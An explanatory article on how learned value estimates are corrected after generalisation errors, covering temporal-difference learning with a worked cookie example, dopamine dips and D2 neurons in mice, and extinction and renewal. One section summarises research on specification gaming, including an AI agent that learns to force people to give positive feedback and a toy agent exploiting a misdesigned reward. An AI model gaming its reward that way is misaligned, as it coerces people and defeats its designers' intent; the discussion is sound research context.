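# How learned value estimates are corrected after generalisation errors, in humans and artificial agents

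## Values, rewards and errors of generalisation

People, other animals and many artificial agents learn the value of things from experience. No situation exactly repeats an earlier one, so a learner has to generalise from similar cases, and it sometimes gets this wrong. A child who liked one red berry may reach for another that tastes foul. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study what happens after such a mistake, and why some mistakes disappear within a few trials while others last for years. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible.

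### Reward and value

Reward here means the signal that the learning system treats as ground truth about how good an outcome was. In an artificial agent, it is a number that a piece of code, the reward function, computes after each step. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes the human counterpart of this function: pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and there are various social drives. A value estimate is a learned prediction of the reward that will follow a situation, an action or a thought.

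Value and reward differ whenever something leads to a reward only later. Queuing at a bakery brings no reward, but it has a high value because bread follows. Agents choose by value estimates because the reward comes after the choice. They also cannot query the reward function in advance about an outcome they have never experienced. As Byrnes points out in another essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, they learn about rewards only by receiving them. For example, someone may expect a second viewing of a film to bore them and then enjoy it more than the first.

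A learner that kept a table with a separate entry for every situation would have no value estimate for a situation until it had been there, and in most realistic problems it would almost never be in the same situation twice. A robot with a camera, for example, will not see exactly the same image again. Generalisation is therefore essential in large problems, as *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, and it also speeds up learning. But it can produce generalisation errors, which are value estimates that are wrong because the learner carried them over from cases that look similar but lead to different rewards.

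### The temporal-difference rule

The standard rule for revising value estimates is temporal-difference learning. At each step the learner compares what it had predicted with what it received plus what it now expects:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the step and s′ the situation after it, V(s) and V(s′) are their value estimates, and r is the reward that arrived in between. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The result, δ, is the prediction error. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

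V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how far the error δ moves the estimate. A positive error raises the estimate, a negative error lowers it, and an error of zero leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that holding a cookie, about to eat it, has a value of 10. Opening the tin comes one step earlier and has a value of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.25. Opening the tin brings no reward, but the prediction error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the value of opening the tin rises by 0.25 × 9 to 2.25 before anyone eats the cookie. Training one value estimate on another instead of on the final outcome is called bootstrapping. It speeds up learning, but it also passes errors backwards, because an error in V(s′), the value of the later state, makes the target for V(s), the value of the earlier one, wrong too.

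A learner that generalises does not store V(s) as a separate number. It stores weights on features, which are properties that many situations have in common, and adds up the weights of the features present:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Each x is 1 if the situation has that feature and 0 if it does not. The update now goes to the weights:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδxᵢ(s)

Every feature present gets the same adjustment, whether or not it was related to the surprise. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares a rule like this to a simple-minded demon that edits an agent's desires to match its rewards. If the agent had 10 points of desire for something that gave a reward of −5, the demon might adjust the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

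Animals behave as if they share a single error among cues in this way. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which monkeys first learned that cue A predicted juice. The experimenters then showed A together with a new cue, X, and gave the same juice. Because A already predicted the juice, there was no error left, and the monkeys later responded less to X than to Y, a cue that had been followed by the same juice when shown with another new cue. Psychologists call this blocking. Some think the animals do learn about X but don't show it, and the evidence for this is mixed.

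The same review describes an opposite procedure, called over-expectation. Rats learn that a light predicts one food pellet and, separately, that a tone predicts one. When the light and tone then appear together, the summed prediction is two pellets, but only one arrives. The error of −1 lowers the value of both cues, to half their former value if they are equally noticeable. Correcting the estimate for the pair therefore makes the estimate for each cue alone wrong, although both had been accurate.

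### The cookie example

Byrnes devised a small numerical example in a dispute over whether ordinary learning would wear away people's concern for one another. A learner values eating its own cookie at V(me) = 10. Someone else eating a cookie looks somewhat like eating one, so the learner values Joe eating his cookie at V(Joe) = 2. The learner's reward is 10 when it eats its own cookie and 0 when Joe eats his, so V(me) is accurate and V(Joe) is a generalisation error.

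When Joe eats, the episode ends with no later value to add, so δ = 0 − 2 = −2 and V(Joe) drops. After he eats a few more cookies, it is close to zero. Byrnes concluded that the learner would eventually stop caring whether Joe was about to eat a cookie.

This version treats the two values as separate numbers, but V(Joe) was above zero only because it shares something with V(me). The learner still gets rewards from its own cookies, and these might keep raising the shared part so that V(Joe) never reaches zero. Three features are enough to check this. Let the weights be 2 for cookie, 8 for self and 0 for Joe, with a learning rate of 0.25. The learner's own cookie has the features cookie and self, so its value is 10, and Joe's has cookie and Joe, so its value is 2. Joe and the learner then take turns.

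| Event | Reward | δ | Cookie | Self | Joe | V(me) | V(Joe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Joe eats | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | 8 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Learner eats | 10 | +0.5 | 1.625 | 8.125 | −0.5 | 9.75 | 1.125 |
| After ten rounds | | | 1.34 | 8.64 | −1.30 | 9.98 | 0.04 |
| In the limit | | 0 | 1.33 | 8.67 | −1.33 | 10 | 0 |

After Joe's first cookie, the cookie weight and the Joe weight each fall by 0.5, which halves V(Joe) to 1.0. V(me) had been correct, but it falls to 9.5 because it uses the same cookie weight. The learner's next cookie is therefore 0.5 better than predicted, so the cookie weight and the self weight each rise by 0.125. This raises V(me) to 9.75 and, through the shared cookie weight, V(Joe) to 1.125.

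The objection is partly right, because the learner's own cookies do raise V(Joe). But they raise it by only 0.125, compared with the loss of 1.0, and the increase shrinks along with the errors, which in the long run fall by a little under 30 per cent a round. The values converge on 10 and 0, so overlap slows the correction but does not by itself prevent it.

After the correction, the learner still gives cookies in general a weight of 1.33, and a negative weight on Joe exactly cancels it. If a stranger, Ann, now picks up a cookie, V(Ann) is 1.33, because the learner has no weight for Ann. Before the correction, it would have been 2. The correction carries over to Ann only in part, through the same shared feature that spread the error. If the learner had watched ten acquaintances eat instead of Joe alone, each with a feature of their own, the cookie weight would have settled at 0.33, and a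 stranger's cookie would have started out nearly neutral. Psychologists use the term discrimination learning for learning to give different values to similar cases with different outcomes. In this model, it works better for newcomers when the corrections have come from many people.

### Interference

The drop in V(me) from 10 to 9.5 is interference, which *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* describes as an update that damages the agent's earlier learning. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it in neural networks as the inner product of two gradients. The gradient of a value estimate lists how much the estimate would change for a small change in each weight. The inner product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds the results.

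In the cookie example, each value's gradient is its feature vector. With the features ordered cookie, self, Joe, the gradient is (1, 1, 0) for V(me) and (1, 0, 1) for V(Joe). The inner product of the two gradients is 1, and the inner product of V(Joe)'s gradient with itself is 2. Joe's first cookie therefore changed V(Joe) by 0.25 × (−2) × 2 = −1 and V(me) by 0.25 × (−2) × 1 = −0.5.

Reducing this number to zero would be a mistake. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) observes that networks with no interference between situations cannot extrapolate at all. Such networks would be lookup tables, and V(Joe) would never have been 2.

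*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* lists the standard reasons to expect interference to cause more trouble in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. Successive experiences resemble one another, so the learner may fit the recent ones at the expense of the rest. For example, if Joe ate a dozen cookies in a row, V(me) would fall almost to 9 before the learner's next cookie began to correct it. The agent's behaviour also keeps changing, which changes the experiences it has, and bootstrapping makes the learning targets change too.

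Bengio and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning easily leads to weights with low interference that generalise too little, while the effect seemed to be reversed in supervised learning, where the network trains on fixed correct answers. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports something similar: value-based agents came to update their estimates much as a lookup table would. By contrast, in networks that learned a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly, using policy gradients, an update in one situation had a large effect on the policy in others. Correcting one estimate in a table-like network does little damage to neighbouring estimates but also does little to fix them, so the agent may have to encounter each wrong estimate more or less separately.

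### Two meanings of "wrong"

The estimate V(Joe) = 2 was wrong about the reward the system receives, because Joe's cookie gave a reward of 0. An estimate can also be wrong relative to what the reward's designer intended. Suppose an engineer wanted the cookie learner to care a little about Joe, but wrote a reward function that rewards only the learner's own cookies. By the engineer's intention, 2 was about right and learning made it worse. The formula for δ doesn't include the intention, so prediction errors can correct only estimates that are wrong about the reward. When the reward function departs from the intention, more learning can make the agent worse by the designer's standard.

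From this point, Byrnes argues that learning will pull a future AI agent's desires towards an ever closer match with its reward function, including the function's flaws. If the reward function counts positive feedback from people, the agent may find that it can force people to give positive feedback, which is usually called specification gaming. An agent that expected coercion to bring little reward would be making an error under such a reward function, and a single success would start to correct it. Nobody has built this type of AI and Byrnes offers no experiment, but the direction of the pull follows from the learning rule.

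In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a toy world with three places. Nothing happens in the common place, and an agent that arrives there usually stays for a long time. The intermediate place gives a reward of −1 per step. The goal comes after it, gives a large reward M, and sends the agent back to the common place. The intermediate place has a negative reward but a high value because it leads to the goal.

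Now suppose the designer confuses value with reward and gives the agent a reward of a twentieth of M for each step it spends in the intermediate place. If M is large and the waits in the common place are long enough, the agent maximises the reward it is given by staying in the intermediate place for good. Its average reward by the designer's real standard is then −1, the lowest that any policy can get in this world. Learning has no error to correct, because the agent predicts a twentieth of M at every step and receives it.

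Designers can mistake value for reward even when they don't write the reward by hand, because the people a machine learns from also choose by value. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common method that infers a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. If people look ahead when they choose, and compare single steps, the inferred "reward" is actually their value function, up to a constant. With longer stretches, it is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect their formal definition of this confusion to be too restrictive to hold exactly in real settings, so their theorem is stronger evidence that small confusions can be ruinous than that they usually are.

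### What correction requires

Correcting an estimate that is wrong about the reward requires four conditions. In a model as simple as the cookie learner, they are also sufficient, as long as the learning rate is small and both events keep happening. Deep networks that bootstrap can still learn wrong estimates when these conditions are met.

To correct a generalisation error, the learner has to encounter the case it got wrong, or at least simulate it. If Joe never eats a cookie where the learner can see him, V(Joe) stays at 2. Sometimes the learner itself avoids the experience that would update its values. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, so his desires have never updated on what smoking is like.

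Correction also needs an informative signal, which meeting the case does not guarantee. Suppose Joe and the learner only ever eat together. All three features are present, the prediction is 2 + 8 + 0 = 10, the reward is 10, and δ is zero. However many meals they share, the learner will still value Joe's cookie, on its own, at 2. This is blocking again, and *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* applies it to desires: once something predicts a reward well, a later candidate for predicting the same reward gets no credit.

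The representation must also be able to distinguish the cases. Without the self and Joe features, a single cookie weight has to serve for both events. If the events alternate, the weight ends up swinging between about 5.7 after the learner's cookie and 4.3 after Joe's, and more experience does not help. Adding one distinguishing feature solves the problem. With only the cookie and self features, the cookie weight can fall to 0 and the self weight can rise to 10.

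Last, the system must still be able to change, a capacity known as plasticity. If the learning rate is zero, prediction errors still occur but do not change the value estimates. A designer might want this, and Byrnes considers switching off updates to an agent's desires, perhaps only in certain situations, so that the agent does not learn to exploit flaws in its reward function. He does not offer a complete solution, because the agent must still generalise its fixed desires to situations it has never met.

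## How dopamine signals narrow a value that has spread too far

In the cookie example, negative prediction errors brought V(Joe) down. Brains seem to have a similar signal. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release the chemical messenger dopamine into the striatum, a region deep in the brain that associates situations and actions with reward. These neurons fire slowly all the time, but an unexpected reward triggers a burst, and when an expected reward fails to come, their firing dips below the background rate. The burst behaves like a positive δ and the dip like a negative one. A cue that never brings reward, but resembles one that does, often produces a burst and then a dip.

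### Two explanations of the burst and dip

A monkey watches two similar doors that open equally often. The left door always has food worth 1 behind it, and the right door never has any. When a door starts to open, the monkey can see that it is a door but not yet which one. Its best prediction is 0.5, so the prediction error δ is +0.5. If it then recognises the right-hand door, the prediction falls to zero and δ is −0.5. Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed in 2002 that dopamine neurons burst and then dip in such cases because the brain briefly assigns part of its belief to the wrong situation and then corrects it. This can happen even when the monkey's values for both doors are exactly right.

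*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models this division of belief explicitly. The simulated animal consists of many small agents, each with its own guess about the current situation, its own values and its own prediction error. An agent whose guess conflicts with what it observes switches to a situation that fits better. The average of all the errors represents the dopamine signal. If there are 100 agents and the door cannot yet be identified, about 50 will guess "food door" and register an error of +1 each, so the average error is +0.5. When the door turns out to be the empty one, those 50 switch, and the average error is −0.5.

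In this model, each agent updates the value of the situation it is leaving, so the 50 mistaken agents also lower their value for the food door, even though it was accurate. Later trials with food raise it again. The same kind of interference lowered V(me) in the cookie example.

The burst and dip could also come from a real generalisation error. A monkey might recognise the empty door at once but still expect food, because the door's value is too high. In that case the dip should come when the food fails to appear, and it should shrink over trials as the value falls. If the cause is a moment of confusion, the dip should come as soon as the monkey recognises the door, and it should recur on later trials as long as recognition takes time. Dopamine neurons respond to a stimulus first with a brief, unselective increase in firing, and only then with a component that reflects its value. Confusion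 and generalisation errors probably both occur, but only a value that is too high needs correcting.

### How dips restore discrimination in mice

Most neurons in the striatum are spiny projection neurons, which receive input from the cortex on small protrusions called spines. A bigger spine usually means a stronger connection. There are two main types of these neurons, one with D1 dopamine receptors and the other with D2. Sho Yagishita, Haruo Kasai and colleagues proposed that dopamine bursts strengthen the inputs to D1 neurons, which spreads value to similar cues, and that dips in dopamine strengthen the inputs to D2 neurons, which restores discrimination between them. The University of Tokyo's *A new window into psychosis* (2020) explains the mouse experiments behind this proposal in plain language.

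The mice learned that a tone predicted a reward, and the team measured how much they licked a tube while it played. The mice also licked when they heard other tones that had never come with a reward. This generalisation depended on D1 receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum. Over the next two days, the team mixed rewarded and unrewarded trials, using tones of 10 and 16 kilohertz in one version, and the mice learned to lick less to the unrewarded tones.

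The team also recorded the activity of dopamine fibres in the accumbens of nine mice during this training. On unrewarded trials, the signal dipped between 1.5 and 3 seconds after the tone began, around when the reward would have come. This seems too late to reflect a brief confusion about which tone was playing, so it fits a value that had spread too far. The team used light-sensitive proteins in the dopamine neurons to make the dips larger or smaller, and concluded that discrimination learning relies on the dips.

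Extinction, in which the rewarded tone itself stops bringing reward, did not seem to need dopamine dips. In the cookie learner, by contrast, the same negative error would drive both extinction and the narrowing of a value that has spread too far. Mice that received gentle stimulation of their dopamine neurons at five pulses a second during extinction did not differ detectably from controls. However, only four mice received it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

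To see what a dip in dopamine does to a connection, the team worked with slices of accumbens tissue. They used a laser to release glutamate, the transmitter that carries signals from the cortex, onto single spines, and made the neuron fire at the same time. They also activated A2A receptors, which respond to adenosine and promote spine growth on D2 neurons. Light pulses to the dopamine fibres, again five a second, kept dopamine steady.

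While dopamine was steady, D2 receptors held back this growth. When the team paused the pulses, the spines grew, and a pause of 0.4 seconds was enough. The current through the stimulated connections also increased, so they had become stronger as well as larger. A one-second burst of dopamine had no detectable effect on D2 spines, whereas D1 spines grew after bursts.

This still left open whether spine growth mattered for learning. The team used a virus to deliver an inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme involved in spine growth, to the accumbens. The inhibitor did not detectably change the resting voltage of D2 neurons or their response to glutamate, so it probably did not just make the cells work badly. Mice with the inhibitor were worse at learning to discriminate between rewarded and unrewarded tones. They were also worse in a version of the task that included both kinds of tone from the first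 day (six treated mice, eight controls, P = 0.04).

The last test used methamphetamine, a drug that can cause psychosis in people. Dopamine dipped significantly on unrewarded trials in seven mice given saline, but not in six given methamphetamine. The dopamine response to reward was similar in the two groups. The treated mice discriminated poorly. In brain slices, methamphetamine made dopamine clear more slowly, which would tend to fill in a short dip.

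A drug that blocks D2 receptors restored discrimination in the treated mice when the team infused it into the accumbens during training, but it had no effect when they infused it only during the final test. The drug therefore seems to have changed what the mice learned, because a drug that only made them lick less should have worked at the test too.

Yagishita suggests that people who cannot correct their values in this way may attach too much significance to harmless things, as when someone with persecutory delusions sees malice in strangers. The experiments measured licking in mice, so this is still a conjecture.

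### What limits the dip as a signal

A dopamine neuron's firing rate can rise far above its background level but cannot fall below zero. At a background rate of five spikes a second, a 0.4-second pause removes about two spikes. In a single neuron, a gap that short would be hard to tell from chance, so the signal depends on many neurons pausing together. Once they have all stopped, a bigger disappointment can only lengthen the pause.

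Unpleasant events can also cause a dip, as missing rewards do. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues found that when rewards were scarce, unpleasant events inhibited most of the dopamine neurons they recorded in mice (*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*). Some dopamine signals don't follow reward value. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues found that dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum respond to how new and how intense a stimulus is. The Tokyo group's account of the accumbens may therefore not hold for the whole striatum.

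The receiving neuron has to detect the dip before dopamine returns. *The critical balance between dopamine D2 receptor and RGS* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2021) models how it might do this for dips of 0.5 to 2 seconds. While dopamine is present, D2 receptors keep activating a protein called Gi, which inhibits the enzyme adenylate cyclase. RGS proteins continually inactivate Gi. When dopamine falls, they inactivate the remaining active Gi, and the enzyme can start the reactions that make the spine grow.

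For this to work, Gi has to inhibit the enzyme strongly before the dip and release it quickly during the dip. In the model, dopamine falls from 0.5 to 0.05 micromolar. With ten times the standard amount of RGS, the enzyme is almost fully active before the dip, so the dip adds very little. With a tenth of the standard amount, Gi persists, so the enzyme does not respond to a one-second dip. The model can detect dips only if D2 receptors and RGS are in balance, and detecting the shortest dips requires a lot of RGS.

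The balance may explain why D2 receptors seem to both help and harm discrimination. *Dopamine D2 receptors mediate two-odor discrimination and reversal learning in C57BL/6 mice* reports that normal mice made fewer errors than mice without D2 receptors. Morita, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine D2L Receptor Is Required for Visual Discrimination and Reversal Learning*, report that mice need the D2L form of the receptor to discriminate between images. Yet blocking D2 receptors helped the mice on methamphetamine. If the drug keeps dopamine high during what should be a dip, blocking some of the receptors could bring Gi signalling back into the range where a dip makes a difference, whereas removing all of them leaves no D2 signalling for a dip to switch off.

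Urakubo and colleagues extend the argument to schizophrenia and DYT1 dystonia, a movement disorder. Earlier studies found overly sensitive D2 receptors and low RGS in schizophrenia, and a balance tilted towards RGS in DYT1 dystonia. The model predicts that D2 neurons would miss short dopamine dips in both disorders. This prediction comes from a simulation, and the study did not measure dip detection in patients.

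Timing also determines which connections change. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier model of both types of neuron. The model starts from the finding that D1 spines grow only if a dopamine burst arrives within about two seconds after the input and the neuron have fired together. It reproduces this time window because the enzyme involved takes about 0.3 seconds to begin responding to the paired firing and then stays ready for around two seconds. The model predicts a similar window for dopamine dips in D2 neurons.

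The cookie learner adjusts only the weights of features that are present. Paired firing could impose a similar limit in the striatum, so that a dopamine dip changes only the connections that were active around that time. The dip would not correct the value of a cue that the animal last met an hour ago. The models show that this mechanism is possible, but they are not independent evidence for it, because several of the people who ran the mouse experiments also worked on the models and fitted them partly to their own data.

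### Separate weights for better and worse than expected

If bursts act on D1 neurons and dips on D2 neurons, the brain has two sets of weights where the cookie learner had one. The value is then the difference between two sums:

V(s) = [p₁x₁(s) + p₂x₂(s) + …] − [n₁x₁(s) + n₂x₂(s) + …]

A positive error increases the p weights of the features present, and a negative error increases their n weights. Neither kind of error reduces a weight. When Joe eats his first cookie, δ is −2, and with a learning rate of 0.25 the n weights for cookie and Joe each rise from 0 to 0.5. V(Joe) is now 2 − 1 = 1, the same as with a single set of weights. The values will always match as long as the two sets learn equally fast.

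The difference is that the learner still stores a p weight of 2 for cookies and adds the correction separately, in the n weights. This affects whether a response can return after extinction, as the next section discusses. It also means that one kind of learning can fail while the other continues. If the n weights cannot change, V(Joe) stays at 2 however many cookies Joe eats.

Uncertain rewards make this failure worse. Suppose a cue pays 20 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 10 cents. Each payment raises the estimate towards 20 cents, and if negative errors have no effect, nothing lowers it. The learner ends up valuing the cue at 20 cents, twice its average value.

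*Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* (Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger model, OVaRLAP, with two sets of weights, p and n. An agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid. Each square activates some of 900 units, and nearby squares activate similar units, so value learned in one square spreads to its neighbours. These activation patterns are fixed, and only the weights change.

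In the first task, hitting a wall gave a reward of −1. A wide passage led to a goal worth 1 and a narrow passage to a goal worth 2. After five episodes, the negative value learned from wall hits had spread so far that the agent placed a low value on the narrow passage. This was also a generalisation error, but it made the value too low. By 500 episodes the error had disappeared, because reward learning had raised the values along the passage.

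Early in training, OVaRLAP hit fewer walls and found the goals in fewer steps than two other algorithms, although simple temporal-difference learning eventually earned at least as much reward. Very wide generalisation made OVaRLAP perform worse. When Fujita and colleagues made the walls painless after 500 episodes, OVaRLAP unlearned the danger fastest. But the other two algorithms stored values in lookup tables and could not generalise, so OVaRLAP's early advantage may come entirely from generalisation. We cannot tell from this comparison whether having two sets of weights helped.

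The second task had painless walls and four goals worth 1 each. Fujita and colleagues switched off learning from negative errors in some agents. In others, they added noise to the fixed patterns, which made some distant squares appear slightly similar. They made both changes in a third group and ran each version 50 times, for about 379 episodes on average.

| Learning from negative errors | Without noise | With noise |
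|---|---|---|
| Intact | Highest values at the goals, in line with the rewards | Nearly the same |
| Switched off | Values too high, with the highest at most two steps from a goal | Highest values sometimes far from any goal, and above any reward available |

Whenever the agent reaches a goal, the noise also adds a little value to some distant square. A single addition makes almost no difference, but if negative errors can't undo them, the additions build up over hundreds of visits until the agent treats an empty square as the best place in the grid. Even strong noise did not have this effect when negative learning was intact. A learner can therefore tolerate quite poor judgements of similarity as long as negative errors still correct its values.

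### Recordings that challenge the D2 account

Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, found that D2 neurons did not, on average, respond more and more to a cue that brought no reward. Such an increase would be expected if dopamine dips strengthen the inputs to these neurons. The researchers recorded 95 D1 neurons in nine mice and 115 D2 neurons in eight, while the mice learned to tell two smells apart in a single session. Sweetened milk followed one smell after 2.5 seconds and never followed the other. The mice smelled each one 100 times, in random order.

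The D1 neurons became more selective as the mice learned. Their response to the rewarded smell stayed about the same on average, while their response to the unrewarded smell declined. D1 selectivity was higher when the mice's licking was more selective (r = 0.55). In D2 neurons, this correlation was weak and not significant (r = 0.15), and the average response to the unrewarded smell did not change significantly.

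Daw and colleagues then trained another group of mice and used light to activate their D1 neurons whenever the unrewarded smell appeared. The mice licked more to that smell and less to the rewarded one, although the light was never on when the rewarded smell appeared. The drop in licking is hard to explain as a simple effect on the tongue or jaw, which suggests that the fall in D1 activity does help mice discriminate between the smells.

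The difference between the two correlations is uncertain. Each mouse contributed four points, one for each quarter of the session, so the points may not be independent. Even if they were, 0.55 and 0.15 would differ by only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Daw and colleagues found better evidence of a difference when they compared D1 and D2 responses directly, animal by animal. D1 responses fell significantly more during the first 25 trials with the unrewarded smell.

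Firing data may not be able to refute a claim about connections, because a neuron's firing depends on all its inputs. If a D2 neuron received a stronger signal about the unrewarded smell from the cortex but also more inhibition from its neighbours, its firing might not change. The stronger signal might also be confined to a few cells. Some D2 neurons did respond more to the unrewarded smell over time, while others responded less.

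D2 neurons also influence D1 neurons. *Local D2- to D1-neuron transmodulation updates goal-directed learning in the striatum* (2020) describes extensive effects of this kind across the striatum when mice learn that an action no longer brings a reward. A change that began in the connections onto D2 neurons could therefore appear in the recordings as a change in D1 firing. But the evidence for this explanation comes from a study of extinction, and the Tokyo group found that extinction in their task did not involve D2 neurons.

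The recordings count against the simplest version of the D2 account. Stronger inputs can suppress licking only by changing what D2 neurons do, and the most obvious change would be in their average firing. A simpler alternative is that learning weakens the inputs to D1 neurons. Dopamine can both strengthen and weaken these connections, so a dip in dopamine might lower the value directly. Daw and colleagues list this as one possible mechanism, along with inhibition from other cells in the striatum and changes in the cortex, but they did not test which is responsible.

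Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. The Tokyo mice usually learned to lick to one tone first and then generalised to others. In the smell experiment, both cues were new, and early licking to the unrewarded smell might have been exploration. These differences can't explain the whole conflict, because the CaMKII inhibitor also impaired learning when mice heard both kinds of tone from the first day. Daw and colleagues also note that Zachry and colleagues had earlier found almost the opposite pattern, with stable D1 responses and growing D2 responses. In the earlier study, mice had to act to obtain a reward or avoid a shock, and there was no comparison of rewarded and unrewarded cues.

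Experiments that remove D2 receptors are also inconclusive. *Distinct roles for primate caudate dopamine D1 and D2 receptors* reports that marmosets with fewer D2 receptors in the caudate, another part of the striatum, responded erratically from trial to trial. It interprets this as a problem with using what they had learned rather than with learning it. If the same is true of mice, we can learn little about dopamine dips from the errors of mice without D2 receptors.

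A more direct test would be to block spine growth in D2 neurons while recording from D1 neurons. If D1 responses to the unrewarded cue still declined and the mice still learned to discriminate, the Tokyo account would be wrong for that task. The evidence that dopamine dips support discrimination learning is stronger than the evidence about which connections they change.

### The width of generalisation in people

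Researchers can measure how far a learned value spreads in living people, although they cannot measure single spines. For *Dopamine regulates stimulus generalization in the human hippocampus*, Kahnt and Tobler (2016) trained people to distinguish two striped patterns at slightly different angles. One pattern paid 20 cents on half its trials, and the other never paid. The paying pattern was at 39 degrees for some people and 51 degrees for others. The next day, 25 people took 400 milligrams of amisulpride, a drug that blocks D2 receptors, and 21 took a placebo. Both groups then saw patterns at 15 new angles and, without feedback, indicated whether each was the one that had paid.

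People in both groups chose "rewarded" most often for an angle that had never been rewarded, slightly further from the unrewarded angle than the rewarded one was. Psychologists call this a peak shift. It happens because the negative value of the unrewarded pattern also spreads to similar angles. Suppose the rewarded angle is 39 degrees and the unrewarded angle is 51. The negative value then reduces the response more at 45 degrees than at 33, so the peak moves below 39. Training people to tell the two patterns apart therefore created a new generalisation error.

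Amisulpride appeared to make generalisation narrower. Kahnt and Tobler found that the response curve had a sharper peak on the drug (kurtosis 6.73) than on placebo (3.29; P = 0.043). In a model fitted to the responses, positive value spread over a width of 17.6 on the drug and 24.6 on placebo (P = 0.035). The width for negative value was also smaller on the drug, but not significantly.

This is fairly weak evidence. The two groups did not differ significantly at any single angle, and Kahnt and Tobler chose kurtosis after looking at the shape of the curves. A follow-up comparison of individual estimates gave a one-sided P = 0.024, but the two-sided equivalent is just under 0.05.

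Amisulpride probably changed how people in the human study used what they had learned the day before. Everyone took a placebo during training, and the two groups learned equally well. They received no feedback on the second day, and the estimated learning rate did not differ between the groups. The result may therefore not contradict the mouse experiments, even though they suggest that blocking D2 receptors should interfere with the detection of dips and leave generalisation too wide. Kahnt and Tobler link the effect to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, where amisulpride altered responses related to similarity. The drug also weakened the coupling between the hippocampus and the dopamine-producing midbrain.

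Value can spread during learning or later, when a person judges a new pattern. In 2012, Kahnt, Tobler and two colleagues used a similar task and a model in which each prediction error also updates the values of similar patterns. The model's predictions matched activity in the striatum, and people who generalised less had stronger coupling between the striatum and the hippocampus. In the 2016 model, an error updates only the value of the pattern on the screen, and value spreads later, when the person judges a new pattern by its similarity to the old ones. A drug taken after training can affect only this later step, so a person may start to respond more selectively without having corrected any learned values.

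## Whether the old value is erased or overlaid

A learned response can disappear while the value behind it survives, and the response often returns after extinction. The temporal-difference rule cannot explain this return, because negative errors during extinction lower the stored value itself and leave no record that it was ever higher. Under this rule, the response in a later test should be no stronger than it was at the end of extinction.

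### Three ways to bring a response back

Most of the experiments use fear instead of reward, but the logic is the same. A rat hears a tone that ends with a mild shock to the feet, and after a few pairings it freezes when the tone begins. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock until the rat stops freezing. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) describes three procedures that bring the freezing back.

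The simplest test of whether the old value survives is to wait. When the tone plays again after a delay, the rat freezes more than it did at the end of extinction. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 studies of the same effect in people. Researchers most often waited about 24 hours before the test.

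A change of surroundings can also bring back an extinguished response. In the standard design, called ABA renewal, the rat learns about the shock in box A, undergoes extinction in box B, and freezes again when it returns to A. According to *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, responses also return in a third place (ABC), or in a new place when training and extinction both happened in the first (AAB).

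In reinstatement, the experimenter gives a few shocks without the tone. The next time the tone plays, the rat freezes, although the tone and shock have not occurred together since the original training.

A learner that stores a single number for the tone cannot show any of these effects. It can show some of them if it also treats the box as a feature. Suppose the outcome has size 10, and the tone and box A each end training with a weight of 5. Extinction in box B then starts at V = 5, and the errors bring V to zero by lowering the tone's weight to 2.5 and box B's to −2.5. Back in box A, V is 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, so the response returns. Shocks without the tone would raise the weight of the box where they occur, which fits the finding that they restore fear better when the rat receives them in the box used for the test.

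However, if training and extinction both take place in box A, both weights end at zero. A new box adds nothing, so this learner cannot show AAB renewal. It also cannot show spontaneous recovery, because its weights do not change while the rat waits in its cage.

### Extinction as a second meaning

The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that extinction leaves the original association in place and adds a new one, that the tone brings no shock in this setting. The tone then has two meanings, and the surroundings determine which one the animal retrieves. The original meaning carries over easily to new places, but the new one depends more on where the animal learned it. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* reports that even in an unfamiliar place, the animal tends to retrieve the memory of the shock. This explains AAB renewal as well as ABA. Bouton treats time as another context, so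 spontaneous recovery is renewal at a later date.

It is hard to say in advance what counts as a context. Gershman and colleagues point out that theorists have counted the conditioning box, the recent run of events, and a random drift of background details as contexts. If anything that restores a response counts as a change of context, no result could refute the theory. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) concludes that the animal has to learn what the extinction context is, which makes it even harder for an experimenter to define one by looking at the room.

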